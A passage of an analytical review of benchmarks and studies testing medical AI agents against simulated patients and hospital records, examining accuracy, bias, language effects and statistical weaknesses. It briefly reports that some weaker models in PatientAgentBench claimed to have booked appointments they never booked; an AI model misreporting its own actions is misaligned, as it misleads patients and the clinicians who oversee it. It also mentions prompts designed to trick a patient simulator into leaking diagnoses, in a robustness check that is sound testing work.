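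Changing the model that played the patient had a smaller effect. As the doctor, GPT-4 scored 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% when GPT-3.5 did, and 46% when Mixtral, an open-weight model, did. With 215 cases, each figure has a standard error of more than three points, so chance may account for some of the gap. But the transcripts also suggest a real cause. GPT-3.5 patients tended to repeat the doctor's question as a denial, while GPT-4 patients more often added something new, such as several colds and a stomach bug in recent months. Schmidgall and colleagues recommend testing every agent against several patient models.

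### Specialties and languages

The same framework includes 260 cases from nine specialties. Claude 3.5 averaged 66.7% accuracy and did best in internal medicine, at 78.3%. GPT-4 got 68.5% in gynecology but only 32.3% in emergency medicine, where the older GPT-3.5 got 41.9%. That last difference is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 is better, because it amounts to three cases (13 correct diagnoses out of 31 versus 10). An average of 29 cases per specialty is enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but too few to rank specialties by difficulty.

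The differences between languages are too large for that explanation. GPT-4 translated the exam-derived cases from English into Chinese, French, Spanish, Hindi, Persian and Korean, and native speakers corrected the translations, giving 749 cases, or 107 per language. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 40.2% in English to 11.2% in Chinese. Claude 3.5 averaged 48.4% over the seven languages, compared with 20.9% for GPT-4, so it was at least possible to solve the translated cases.

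GPT-3.5 scored 35.4% in Korean, nearly as high as in English, and 1.9% in Persian. GPT-4o, a newer model from the same company, scored only 3.7% in Korean. The gap between the two models in Korean is more likely due to a breakdown in the conversation than to a difference in medical knowledge, since the simulated patient also has to speak the language and the moderator has to recognize the diagnosis. Either problem would be equally bad for a real Korean patient, but the two would need different fixes. The native speakers also weren't required to have medical training, so they may have missed errors in the clinical wording.

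Tools also produced uneven results. A notebook in which the doctor agent kept lessons from earlier patients improved Llama 3's accuracy by as much as 92% in relative terms, to about 41%, whereas GPT-3.5 got worse with every tool. The agent recorded a lesson only after the simulation had confirmed its diagnosis. Clinics rarely have such confirmation, and a real emergency department may not learn the final diagnosis for weeks, if ever. The notebook also makes the agent's decisions harder to repeat, because how it treats each patient depends a little on which patients came before.

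### Biases written into the prompt

Schmidgall and colleagues also tested how bias affects a consultation. They defined 23 biases and added a few sentences describing one of them to the standing instructions of the doctor or the patient. Some were cognitive biases, such as giving too much weight to a recent case. Others were implicit biases about characteristics such as race, gender and education. In one version, the patient's instructions described discomfort with the doctor's sexual orientation and a lack of trust in the doctor's judgment.

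Biases lowered GPT-4's average accuracy only slightly, from 52% to between 48% and 51%, depending on the kind of bias and whether the doctor or the patient had it. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 37% to 29% when the doctor had a cognitive bias. The simulated patients also rated their doctors afterward, and those with implicit biases reported much less confidence in them. This result is nearly circular, because these patients had been instructed to distrust the doctor.

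Hassan, Liu and colleagues, in *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*, found much bigger effects with a newer model, GPT-4.1. Their simulated doctor could ask up to five questions, order tests, and then consult a simulated specialist. Implicit biases lowered accuracy by up to 24 percentage points and cognitive biases by up to 32. The largest drop, from 80% to 48% on the exam-derived cases, came from premature closure, the habit of settling on a diagnosis too early. In one transcript from the racial bias condition, the doctor put sickle cell disease high on its list of possible diagnoses because the patient was a young Black man, and soon declared further testing unnecessary.

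Each of these numbers rests on only 25 cases. The 24-point drop for race is the difference between 20 correct diagnoses and 14. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two separate groups of 25 about one time in eight, and this gap was one of the two largest among 22 such comparisons for implicit bias. All 66 combinations of bias and case set came out below the baseline, which is hard to dismiss. But the comparisons within each case set share a single baseline of 25 cases, so a lucky baseline would have made every bias look harmful. The baseline also had no added sentence. A neutral sentence of the same length would have shown how much of the loss came from distraction.

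A more basic problem with both experiments is that they don't separate a model's own prejudice from its willingness to act prejudiced when instructed. The prompt tells the doctor that it is uncomfortable with the patient, that it doesn't trust the patient's judgment, and that this affects how it behaves. An unprejudiced model that followed these instructions faithfully would lose accuracy and be classed as biased, while a strongly prejudiced model that refused instructions that sound discriminatory would keep its accuracy and be classed as robust.

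In the tests of gender bias, GPT-4 openly refused the biased instruction in 25 of 215 dialogues, but Schmidgall and colleagues warn that these refusals don't show that GPT-4 is free of the bias. Its small losses may therefore reflect safety training more than fairness. To find out whether a model has its own bias, researchers have to change the patient and keep the instructions the same, as paired cases do.

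The experiments are still useful for the narrower purpose of studying how slanted remarks affect an agent. Such remarks can reach a real agent through its instructions or through a note in the record that calls a patient difficult. Hassan and colleagues give some reason to think that such a remark could lead an agent to a worse diagnosis.

### Agents that stop asking too soon

Newer models have much more medical knowledge, but they still tend to stop asking for information too soon. The clearest evidence comes from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, in which Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The model requests items one at a time from the case file, rather than questioning a simulated patient, and then commits to a diagnosis and a treatment. It does this in three rounds, covering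 the first outpatient visit, the first week on the ward, and the planning of long-term treatment.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Models made about 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. Some asked for one or two items and then decided without reading the genetic results that determine the choice of treatment.

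Models that obtained more of the available information also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that asking more would fix a weak model, since a strong model may both ask more and reason better, but it is consistent with how the errors unfolded. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, it was still not fully right by the third round 66% of the time. When the first diagnosis was correct, the final one fell short about half the time, mostly because the model kept the right disease but didn't add the detail that later rounds required. For example, "acute myeloid leukemia" may be enough in the first round, but by the third the answer has to include the genetic subtype and the risk category.

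These problems were hard to detect from the models' written reasoning. Another model graded the reasoning on a ten-point scale designed for physicians' notes, and 91% of the samples met the threshold for high quality. Across the 17 models that showed their full reasoning, higher reasoning scores were associated with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.56), but there were exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, for example, averaged 8.9 out of 10 for its reasoning but scored 56.4% overall. A physician who supervises an agent by reading its explanation would find a sensible argument from the facts the agent had, and could easily overlook a test it never ordered.

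Braitsch and colleagues used only twenty cases, which they chose to be hard. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead generated new cases in bulk for *ClinDEF*. Their program picks a disease from a database that links diseases with symptoms, looks it up in a medical encyclopedia, and has a model write a matching patient. Because the cases are new, a tested model can't have memorized them. The study tested each of fifteen models on five sets of 300 patients, with GPT-5 playing the patient and supplying the test results. Accuracy ranged from 48.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, to 72.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

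History-taking was again a weak point. No model scored above 3.8 out of 10 for the completeness of the history. Qwen2.5-7B got that top score but was the least accurate model, so a fuller history isn't enough if the model can't use it. More exchanges didn't always mean higher accuracy either. DeepSeek-R1 settled on a diagnosis after about 4 exchanges and was right 63.4% of the time, while GPT-4.1-mini took about 8 and was right 71.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini with fewer than 7 exchanges.

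The models were also overconfident. Even the best model scored only 4 out of 10 for acknowledging uncertainty, and the models rarely offered a provisional diagnosis or suggested waiting to see how the symptoms developed. This matters in triage because a nurse who reads "probably indigestion, but I haven't ruled out the heart" will act differently from one who reads "indigestion".

ClinDEF also provides a better test of how much the choice of patient simulator matters. Tang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5. The three rankings of the fifteen models were almost the same, with correlations of about 0.95, and the top four models did not change places. This supports using the rankings to choose between agents, but the accuracy figures could still depend on the simulator, because a more forthcoming patient could raise every model's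 score without changing the order.

### Difficult patients and different patients

Most simulated patients are cooperative. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, uses six patient personalities: cooperative, anxious, terse, stoic, skeptical and confused. For example, a stoic patient plays down symptoms, and a confused one forgets details. The agent is a primary care assistant that has to find out what the patient needs and how urgent it is, without making a definitive diagnosis. It has 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments, requesting refills and contacting the patient's doctor.

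Ten models went through the same 1,200 scenarios. Separate copies of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded every conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, with 3 as the passing mark. The models differed most on triage, where Claude Opus 4.8 passed 88% of the time and the two weakest models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, passed 32%. Even weak models reliably reacted to obvious emergencies. In the usual failure, a patient with several illnesses and a long list of drugs asked for a refill, and the agent arranged it without asking how the patient felt.

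The patient's personality affected the scores more than anything else in the study. The table gives the largest difference between patient groups that any one model showed.

| What differed between patients | Quality graded | Largest difference (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Triage | 0.79 |
| Personality | Clinical safety | 0.69 |
| Gender identity | Helpfulness | 0.19 |
| Gender identity | All six combined | 0.14 |
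| Age group | All six combined | 0.11 |

The 0.79-point difference was for GPT-5.5, one of the best models overall. That is a large effect, since the overall scores of the best and worst models differ by only 1.15 points. Skeptical, stoic and terse patients lowered triage scores the most, probably because they volunteer the least information.

The small figures for age and gender identity are encouraging, with some reservations. They come mostly from the combined score, which averages six qualities and so tends to smooth out differences, whereas the personality figures come from single qualities. The benchmark also didn't set out to vary race or income. Nine of the ten models scored lower on helpfulness with transgender patients than with any of the other four gender identities, a pattern that chance alone would very rarely produce. But all ten models faced the same scenarios and graders,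 so their results aren't independent. If the transgender patients happened to have harder problems, every model would have shown the gap.

The benchmark doesn't use paired cases. It draws age, gender and illness independently for each scenario, so a transgender woman and a cisgender man in the data usually have different complaints. The comparison therefore tests whether performance is equal across groups, not whether the same case gets equal care regardless of group. Vatanparvar and colleagues say that clinicians would have to review the cases to tell bias from justified differences in care.

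The grading adds another uncertainty. Scores from clinicians and the two grading models were within one point of each other in 79% to 93% of conversations, depending on the quality being graded. Clinicians agree with each other about as often, but one point is five times the largest demographic difference in the table. Averages over hundreds of conversations can still reveal small differences if the graders make the same errors for every group. The two graders were also among the models tested and ranked first and second, although they didn't know which model they were grading.

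### Agents against physicians

Scores like these should be compared with those of human physicians, and three physicians are too few. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's medical agent AMIE with 21 primary care physicians. Human actors played the patients, so no model could invent the patient's side. The study used 100 scenarios of three visits each, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment between visits. AMIE and a physician each saw every patient by text chat, in random order, and both could consult clinical guidelines. Three specialists then rated the plans for each case without knowing who had written them.

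One of AMIE's two agents talks with the patient, while the other reads the guidelines and writes the plan in the background. The specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, against 72% for the physicians. The figures were 96% and 80% on the second visit, and 98% and 81% on the third. AMIE was no better than the physicians at avoiding unnecessary tests.

AMIE and the physicians differed most in precision. On the first visit, 96% of AMIE's treatment recommendations were precise enough, compared with 62% of the physicians'. AMIE named the drug, dose and duration, but a busy doctor who writes a shorter plan may also know these details. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, said in The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* that many of the advantages came from precise and complete plans rather than clear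 differences in clinical correctness. AMIE's knowledge of drugs had gaps. On a test of medication questions, it answered 57.9% of the harder ones correctly with reference works at hand, compared with 47.8% for the physicians.

AMIE's special design helped mainly because AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model by 2026. The Decoder reports that nearly all of the design's advantage disappeared when the researchers used it with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model could apparently reason in a structured way and follow guidelines without that help. A hospital therefore can't assume that an elaborate design will improve a newer model's reliability by the same amount.

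Design still matters, however. Vatanparvar and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions to require it to screen patients before acting, and its overall score rose by 0.21 points with the same model. They used the benchmark's own feedback to write those instructions, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The two results are compatible because strong models seem to need less help with reasoning but still have to be told to ask about symptoms when a patient requests a refill.

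Microsoft's system MAI-DxO produced the most striking comparison with physicians. *Science* published the study on October 22, 2026, after an earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). The system has a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue about them and weigh the value of each further test against its price. The study tested it on 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each one, the system starts with a short summary, chooses its questions and tests, and decides when to stop.

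MAI-DxO solved 83% of these cases, and 80% of a second set from an emergency department, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). How far ahead of physicians that puts it depends on what the physicians could use. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives these figures:

| Cases | Physicians' conditions | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
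|---|---|---|---|
| Journal puzzles | No references | 22% | 83% |
| Journal puzzles | Textbooks and internet search | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency department | Not specified | 47% | 80% |

The system was 3.7 times as accurate as physicians working from memory and 2.3 times as accurate as those who could look things up. In the emergency cases the ratio was 1.7. The advantage is large in every row, but it shrinks as the comparison gets closer to ordinary work. 박 also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists, while in a hospital specialists or a team would handle cases this difficult. The last row is the relevant comparison for whether the system could replace the emergency doctor on duty. For a patient whose illness has baffled several clinics, the fair comparison would be with specialists, which the study doesn't include.

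The main results for AMIE and MAI-DxO are averages, so they don't show how much either system's performance varies between runs or patient groups.

### From simulated patients to real ones

Simulation is good at exposing failures. Some of the weaker models in PatientAgentBench reported booking appointments that they had never booked, and there is no reason to expect them to stop doing this with real patients. The same applies to an agent that stops asking questions before it has seen the decisive test. Simulated patients are mostly easier than real ones because they answer at once, don't leave, and give histories that fit a disease, so there is little case for trying an agent with real patients if it fails with simulated ones.

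Success is weaker evidence, for the same reasons. Clinicians often find the simulated conversations realistic, but a realistic conversation can still be unusually easy. ClinDEF's patients have the symptoms that an encyclopedia lists for their disease, and many real patients don't. Even so, five clinicians who reviewed 200 ClinDEF cases judged 93.5% of them realistic and medically consistent. In PatientAgentBench, clinicians gave the conversations an average of 4.78 out of 5 for realism. Three physicians, all among the paper's own authors, gave the older AgentClinic patients 6.7 out of 10 and complained that the patients talked too much and repeated the doctor's questions. According to The Decoder, Catherine Pope, a medical sociologist at Oxford, told the Financial Times that the work on AMIE and on the hospital agent MIRA remains some distance from "the messy, complex, human world of everyday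 healthcare".

Every patient in AgentClinic and every puzzle from the *New England Journal of Medicine* also has a disease to find, so these cases can't be used to measure an agent's false positive rate. An agent that suspected a rare illness in everybody might do very well on the puzzles but order unnecessary scans for people with indigestion. MAI-DxO's attention to the cost of tests guards against this to some extent, but only a trial on ordinary patients could show whether it's enough. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Google has tried AMIE with real patients.

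Simulations are least informative about patient groups, because a simulated patient's group is often just a label. PatientAgentBench assigns personality independently of age and gender, so its eighty-year-olds are no more likely to play down their pain than its twenty-year-olds. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the label, but in real life age, education, culture and language all affect how people describe their symptoms, and the way symptoms were described affected the scores most.

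Suppose an agent's triage scores 3.8 points with talkative patients and 3.0 with terse ones, whatever their age. If 60% of older patients and 20% of younger ones are terse, the older group will average 3.32 and the younger group 3.64. This gap of 0.32 is almost three times the largest age difference in PatientAgentBench. A test that changed only the patient's age would miss it, because age itself does not affect the agent's triage.

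## Agents tested on real hospital records

Hospital records make a test more realistic in one respect, because they come from real patients, many with several illnesses and long lists of drugs, whose blood results came from a laboratory rather than a language model. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) describes MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), an agent developed at TUD Dresden, Heidelberg University and other institutions. MIRA works through such records from the first question to hospital admission. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already outdated when the paper appeared, so newer agents may do better on the same cases.

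### How MIRA works through a case

MIRA works in a sandbox, a sealed copy of an electronic health record system, so nothing it orders reaches a real patient. According to The Decoder, its eleven tools offer more than 85,000 options, nearly all of them procedures. The other menus are much shorter, with 246 blood values, 28 urine values, 176 microbiology tests, and scans of 19 body regions. MIRA places its orders in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, and can request only tests on the menus. In the peer reviews *Nature* published with the paper, a surgeon welcomed this limit because it leaves a language model less room to make things up.

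A case runs as follows:

1. MIRA receives the patient's main complaint and questions a patient simulator, one or two questions at a time.
2. It calls a planning tool, which writes out the next steps with conditions attached, such as using a CT scan if ultrasound isn't available.
3. It retrieves the findings of the physical examination, orders tests and reads the results.
4. It plans again, prescribes drugs, requests any surgery, and admits the patient with a diagnosis.

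In an example from Ferber and colleagues, the patient has a cough, a fever and trouble breathing. MIRA orders a long list of blood tests and a chest CT scan, with a note to the radiologist to look for pneumonia. The white blood cell count is high, and the scan report describes dense consolidation in the left lung. Three of the blood tests come back as "N/A" because nobody had ordered them for the real patient. MIRA diagnoses pneumonia and prescribes two antibiotics along with the patient's usual drugs.

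MIRA reads a Boston doctor's examination findings and a radiologist's report of the scan, but doesn't examine the patient or look at the scan itself. A radiologist who describes an inflamed appendix has already done much of the diagnostic work, so MIRA's accuracy depends partly on the people who wrote the record.

The patient simulator works from the patient's documented history and list of drugs, and is instructed to deny any symptom that the history doesn't mention. Ferber and colleagues checked it more thoroughly than most. They rephrased 622 questions from the conversations, and a physician found 99.4% of the new answers consistent with the old ones. The simulator never revealed the diagnosis in 933 conversations, or in response to 880 prompts designed to trick it into revealing it.

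### Accuracy by disease and against specialists

MIRA was tested on 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, in which each patient had one of eight diseases. Ferber and colleagues report that it named the right disease in 88.9% of cases without being given the list of eight. Its accuracy ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia.

MIRA's overall accuracy depends on the mix of diseases. Appendicitis accounts for about a quarter of the cases, and without it MIRA's accuracy would be about 85%. A hospital that sees more pneumonia and less appendicitis should expect lower accuracy, but it's hard to say how much lower because there were only 29 pneumonia cases. MIRA got 21 of them right, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 53% to 87%.

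The scoring was also fairly lenient. Another language model compared MIRA's diagnosis with the recorded one and ignored most differences in detail. For example, "choledocholithiasis with possible cholecystitis" (a stone in the bile duct, and perhaps an inflamed gallbladder) counted as a correct diagnosis of cholecystitis. A physician who rechecked a sample agreed with the grader 96.5% of the time, so the grader followed the rules. But the rules only required MIRA to find the right disease, even if it misjudged the severity.

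Four board-certified physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same patient simulator and the same menus. MIRA got 87.8% of these cases right and the physicians 78.1%. Because both handled the same patients, the most informative cases are those that only one of them got right:

| Disease | All cases | Shared cases | Only MIRA right | Only the specialist right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 148 | 43 | 5 | 0 |
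| Cholecystitis | 129 | 45 | 4 | 2 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 90 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| Diverticulitis | 54 | 44 | 6 | 3 |
| Pancreatitis | 52 | 42 | 8 | 1 |
| Urinary tract infection | 49 | 45 | 11 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 29 | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 23 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 574 | 311 | 48 | 18 |

Chance would very rarely produce a split as uneven as 48 to 18 (p = 0.0003). The numbers for single diseases are too small to support a similar conclusion, and none of the eight differences remains significant after correction for multiple tests. MIRA and the specialists tied on pancreatic cancer, and the 8 to 3 split for pneumonia could easily be due to chance, although The Decoder reported that MIRA outperformed doctors in diagnosing conditions such as these.

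MIRA was wrong in 38 of the shared cases, and the specialist was right in 18 of those. A physician who worked up each case independently would therefore have had the correct answer for almost half of MIRA's errors, but one who only read MIRA's conclusion might have caught fewer.

The comparison with physicians has a few weaknesses. Each case went to only one of the four physicians, who handled about 78 cases each on average, so one weak performer could account for much of the gap. The physicians worked in Germany, some of them at Heidelberg University Hospital according to EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden center where the project's senior researcher works. They were diagnosing Boston patients through unfamiliar software. The original comparison group of four residents and two specialists was even weaker, and Ferber and colleagues recruited the four board-certified physicians only after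 reviewers objected.

The software may also have discouraged the physicians from ordering tests. Hospital doctors usually order blood tests in panels, but here they had to pick each value from a list of about 250. They requested 28% of the blood values in the original records, while MIRA requested 51%. One reviewer argued that an agent that gains accuracy by ordering more tests is simply expensive. Ferber and colleagues replied that the extra tests were cheap blood values and that MIRA didn't order more scans than the physicians. Their tables support this, as MIRA requested fewer superfluous scans than the specialist in 130 cases and more in 22, although it missed more of the scans that the Boston doctors had ordered.

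MIRA's largest advantages over the physicians are the least informative. It documented 95% of the drugs patients took at home. The specialists documented 12.5%, even when "continue home medications" counted as a full answer. MIRA's instructions told it to list every drug, while emergency doctors often leave that job to the ward. A reviewer wrote that an earlier version of this result "measures compliance with a system prompt, not clinical competence", and Ferber and colleagues now present it as a test of documentation.

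The same objection applies to part of the treatment results. MIRA's prescriptions followed guidelines 81% of the time, compared with 46% for the specialists, but pain relief accounts for much of the gap, and MIRA's planning instructions explicitly mention painkillers. The antibiotic results were mixed. MIRA followed the guideline in only 55% of appendicitis cases, compared with 13% for the specialists. The specialists did slightly better in cholecystitis, at 82% to MIRA's 71%, a difference that chance could explain.

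### Changing what the patient says

One reviewer asked how MIRA would cope with other languages and personalities. Ferber and colleagues took 80 cases, ten for each disease, and ran them with six different additions to the simulated patient's instructions. MIRA had diagnosed 94% of these cases correctly without any addition. Ferber and colleagues give these results:

| Change to the patient | Accuracy | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | p | Corrected p |
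|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a different sex | 84% | 9 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.129 |
| Insists on being healthy | 86% | 8 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.547 |
| Has a friend with similar symptoms and cancer | 88% | 7 | 2 | 0.180 | 0.547 |
| Speaks only French | 88% | 6 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.547 |
| Speaks only German | 89% | 7 | 3 | 0.344 | 0.688 |
| Is very anxious | 92% | 4 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The p-values come from an exact paired test, which uses only the cases whose result changed. When the patient stated a different sex, ten results changed. If the statement had no effect on average, each of these ten would be equally likely to change in either direction.

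- Ten tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences.
- One sequence has all ten cases going from right to wrong, and ten sequences have exactly nine doing so. The chance of nine or more is therefore 11/1,024.
- A split this lopsided in the opposite direction would have been just as surprising, which doubles the figure to 22/1,024, or 0.021.

This result would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if it came from a single test, but it was one of six. If the tests were independent and none of the changes had an effect, at least one p-value this low would turn up about 12% of the time. Ferber and colleagues corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of the six p-values by six. The corrected value is 0.129, which is not significant.

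Ferber and colleagues told the reviewers that MIRA's performance "remained stable across all six bias conditions". The data don't show that, because accuracy fell in all six conditions and 80 cases are too few to rule out a serious problem. If stating a different sex really does lower accuracy by ten points, with cases changing at the rates seen here, a test with 80 cases would produce a significant result after correction only about four times in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 2.5 to 17.5 points, and a loss of 17.5 points would be very serious in a hospital.

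That pattern may be partly due to chance, because all six conditions share one baseline of 80 runs, as in the experiments by Hassan and colleagues. That baseline may have been unusually high. MIRA's accuracy over all 574 cases was 88.9%, yet it scored 94% in a sample that gave more weight to pneumonia, the disease on which it was least accurate. If its usual accuracy on these cases is closer to 89%, the drops of 5 to 6 points for German and French could disappear. The result for the different sex would still be about five points below that.

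Rerunning the unchanged cases would help to settle this, but I found no such reruns in the tables for this test or the replies to the reviewers. Six changes to each of 80 cases account for all 480 runs that Ferber and colleagues count. The share of results that would change on a rerun alone is therefore unknown. If it were 12%, about ten of the 80 results would change, although a split as uneven as 9 to 1 would still be unusual. With the anxious patient, seven results changed, but the net loss was one case, or about one percentage point.

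Even a confirmed drop in accuracy would not show that MIRA is biased against one sex. The added instruction told the simulated patient to state a sex and ignore anything in the history that contradicted it, but the examination findings, blood results and scan reports still belonged to the original patient. A patient who claims to be a woman might then have a CT report that mentions a prostate. In the pneumonia example above, the normal range printed beside the hemoglobin result (13.7 to 17.5) is the range for men. MIRA may have lost accuracy because the evidence was contradictory, and a careful physician might also hesitate over such a record.

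Some changes in diagnosis could be reasonable. Of the nine cases that went wrong, three were pancreatitis, two were cholecystitis, two were pneumonia and two were urinary tract infections. Urinary tract infections are much more common in women, so a doctor should suspect one less readily in a man with the same symptoms. The pneumonia cases are harder to explain this way.

The published counts also combine men presented as women with women presented as men. The 9 to 1 split compares original cases with altered ones, not men with women. If MIRA did worse on patients presented as women, it would get fewer cases right when men were changed to women and more right when women were changed to men, so the combined count would partly hide the effect. A better test would report the two directions separately, run each version several times, and either change the patient's sex throughout the record or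 use only cases where nothing in the record reveals it.

MIRA lost far less accuracy in French and German than GPT-4 did in Chinese in AgentClinic. But French and German are easier cases, and in MIRA's test only the patient spoke another language. The examination findings and scan reports stayed in English, so MIRA could make up for a poor conversation by reading them. This would also explain why the six changes made no difference in appendicitis, where MIRA got all 60 altered cases right.

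MIRA also got all 60 altered cases of pancreatic cancer right, but for this disease only, it could read a summary of documents from before the admission, including outside scans and biopsy results. Some of these patients had already been diagnosed when they came to the hospital.

When the patient kept mentioning a friend with cancer, MIRA's accuracy on cholecystitis fell from ten cases out of ten to six. A difference of four cases is weak evidence, but it is the largest drop for any disease in the study, and patients often make remarks like that in real consultations.

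### Which patients the records leave out

Every patient in the set was ill enough to stay in the hospital, because MIMIC-IV has too little information about people who went home from the emergency department. The main test therefore can't show whether MIRA would admit people unnecessarily. After two reviewers raised this, Ferber and colleagues built 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, half of them milder. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed and 9 of the 42 who could safely have gone home. Erring on the side of admission is sensible, but hospitals with few free beds might find that rate of unnecessary admissions hard to accept. The 80 cases are variants of only 20 templates, so admitting all 38 patients who needed a bed is weaker evidence than it would be if the cases were unrelated.

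The case selection also removed many of the hardest patients. Ferber and colleagues used both the emergency department's diagnosis and the discharge diagnosis to exclude people whom the hospital had first admitted for something completely different. This makes the scoring fair, since neither MIRA nor the physicians could be expected to find a disease that only became apparent days later. But it also means that the Boston doctors had recognized the illness early in nearly every case. The study therefore largely leaves out the patients whom emergency doctors misjudge most badly, who would benefit most from a second opinion.

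Physicians then reviewed 600 candidate cases and excluded 26 because essential evidence was missing from the record. Six of the excluded cases were pneumonia, while 29 pneumonia cases remained. Some of the patients had brought a chest X-ray from another hospital, which the Boston doctors could see but which was not in the database. Ferber and colleagues argue that including such cases would test the database rather than the agent. That is a fair defense of the comparison with physicians, who had the same gaps. But a hospital that installs an agent will still have patients who arrive with a scan on a disc, and it is unknown how MIRA would handle them. Missing imaging can matter a great deal, as it did in the liver cancer study mentioned earlier.

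Another reviewer worried that the simulated patient was a "perfect historian", because its answers came from a history that a doctor had already put in order. Ferber and colleagues answered that the doctor's questions always shape emergency histories, and that less than half of what the simulated patients said was relevant to the diagnosis. They also noted that MIRA and the physicians faced the same patient. This supports the ranking, but the 88.9% could still be lower with patients who ramble or forget. They also cited the robustness test, but it is too small to be strong evidence.

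A physician who reviewed the first-day evidence for 90 of the cases agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time. The specialists who had to collect the evidence themselves were right 78% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because confirming a diagnosis is easier than finding one, but the gap suggests much of the difficulty is in choosing what to ask and which tests to order.

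### Results that exist only if someone ordered the test

Unlike simulations, hospital records contain results only for the tests that doctors ordered at the time. If the Boston doctors used a CT scan and the agent asks for an ultrasound, it gets no result, even if the request was sensible.

Reviewers criticized this as unrealistic. Ferber and colleagues replied that the alternative is to let a language model invent the missing result, which is risky for a patient who takes 26 drugs and whose blood values depend on all of them. They also compared a missing result to a broken laboratory machine or an unavailable ultrasound. The first argument is convincing, but the second is weaker because equipment failures, unlike gaps in the records, don't depend on what the doctor suspected.

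The pattern of missing results can also reveal what the original doctors suspected. Doctors order a CT scan of the lung arteries when they suspect a pulmonary embolism, so the existence of that scan is a clue. An agent that requests many tests can pick up such clues from which results come back. The physicians in the comparison could do the same, but they requested fewer blood tests and so saw less of the pattern.

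This could also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the Boston doctors had ordered fewer scans for one group of patients with the same symptoms. An agent that requested the right scan for everybody would get "N/A" more often for that group and make more mistakes, even though it had treated all the groups alike. An agent that copied the doctors' habits would score well on matching the original orders.

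MIRA's results can't show whether anything like this happened. None of the 52 supplementary tables breaks down its accuracy by patients' sex, age or race, although MIMIC-IV records all three.

### One hospital and possibly familiar data

All 574 patients went to the same academic medical center in Boston. A reviewer noted that few hospitals perform as many major operations for pancreatic cancer. Ferber and colleagues pointed out that pancreatic cancer makes up only 4% of the cases and that the other seven diseases are common everywhere. But hospitals differ in how they investigate and document even common diseases. Other hospitals have different scanners and habits, and their radiologists may write vaguer reports.

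Some of the original prescriptions also no longer match current practice, because the admissions date from 2008 to 2019. Ferber and colleagues compared the original treatments with recent guidelines and found that agreement was generally high for fluids and pain relief but lower for antibiotics. They therefore graded MIRA's treatments against current guidelines instead of the record for every disease except pancreatic cancer. Diagnoses become outdated more slowly than antibiotic choices, but an agent that learned to imitate these records would still learn some outdated treatments.

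Many studies use MIMIC-IV, which contains records from a single hospital, so their results confirm one another less than they seem to. AgentClinic took some of its cases from this database, and many triage studies also use it. If several agents do well on these records, they may all be benefiting from the same thorough radiology reports.

GPT-4o's training data may also have included MIMIC-IV. A reviewer raised this possibility and asked for a warning that the scores may be an upper bound. Ferber and colleagues added one, but they consider an overlap unlikely because researchers must register, complete a training course and sign an agreement before they can download the records. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the company doesn't disclose its training data. Excerpts from the records can also reach the open web through papers and shared code, despite the registration requirement.

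Overlap with the model's training data would weaken the comparison with physicians more than most of the other problems, because a tidy patient history helps both the physicians and the model, but only the model could have seen the cases in advance. The same reviewer had suggested running MIRA on several thousand more cases, especially from outside MIMIC-IV. Ferber and colleagues declined, saying that their sample was already larger than those of similar studies, and released their code so that others could run the additional tests. More cases from MIMIC-IV would reduce the uncertainty about pneumonia but would not resolve the question of overlap. Records from another hospital, created after the model's training ended, would address both the overlap and the dependence on records from Boston.

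## Repeated runs and reworded cases

Ferber and colleagues did not report how often MIRA changes its diagnosis when given the same case again. Some of the same researchers did so in a follow-up, *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026). They adapted MIRA to run on a hospital's own computers, so that no patient data has to leave the building, and ran every case five times. They wanted to know whether the agent is more likely to be right when it keeps reaching the same diagnosis. If so, a hospital could let it handle the cases where its diagnosis stays the same and pass the others to a doctor.

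### Agreement between runs
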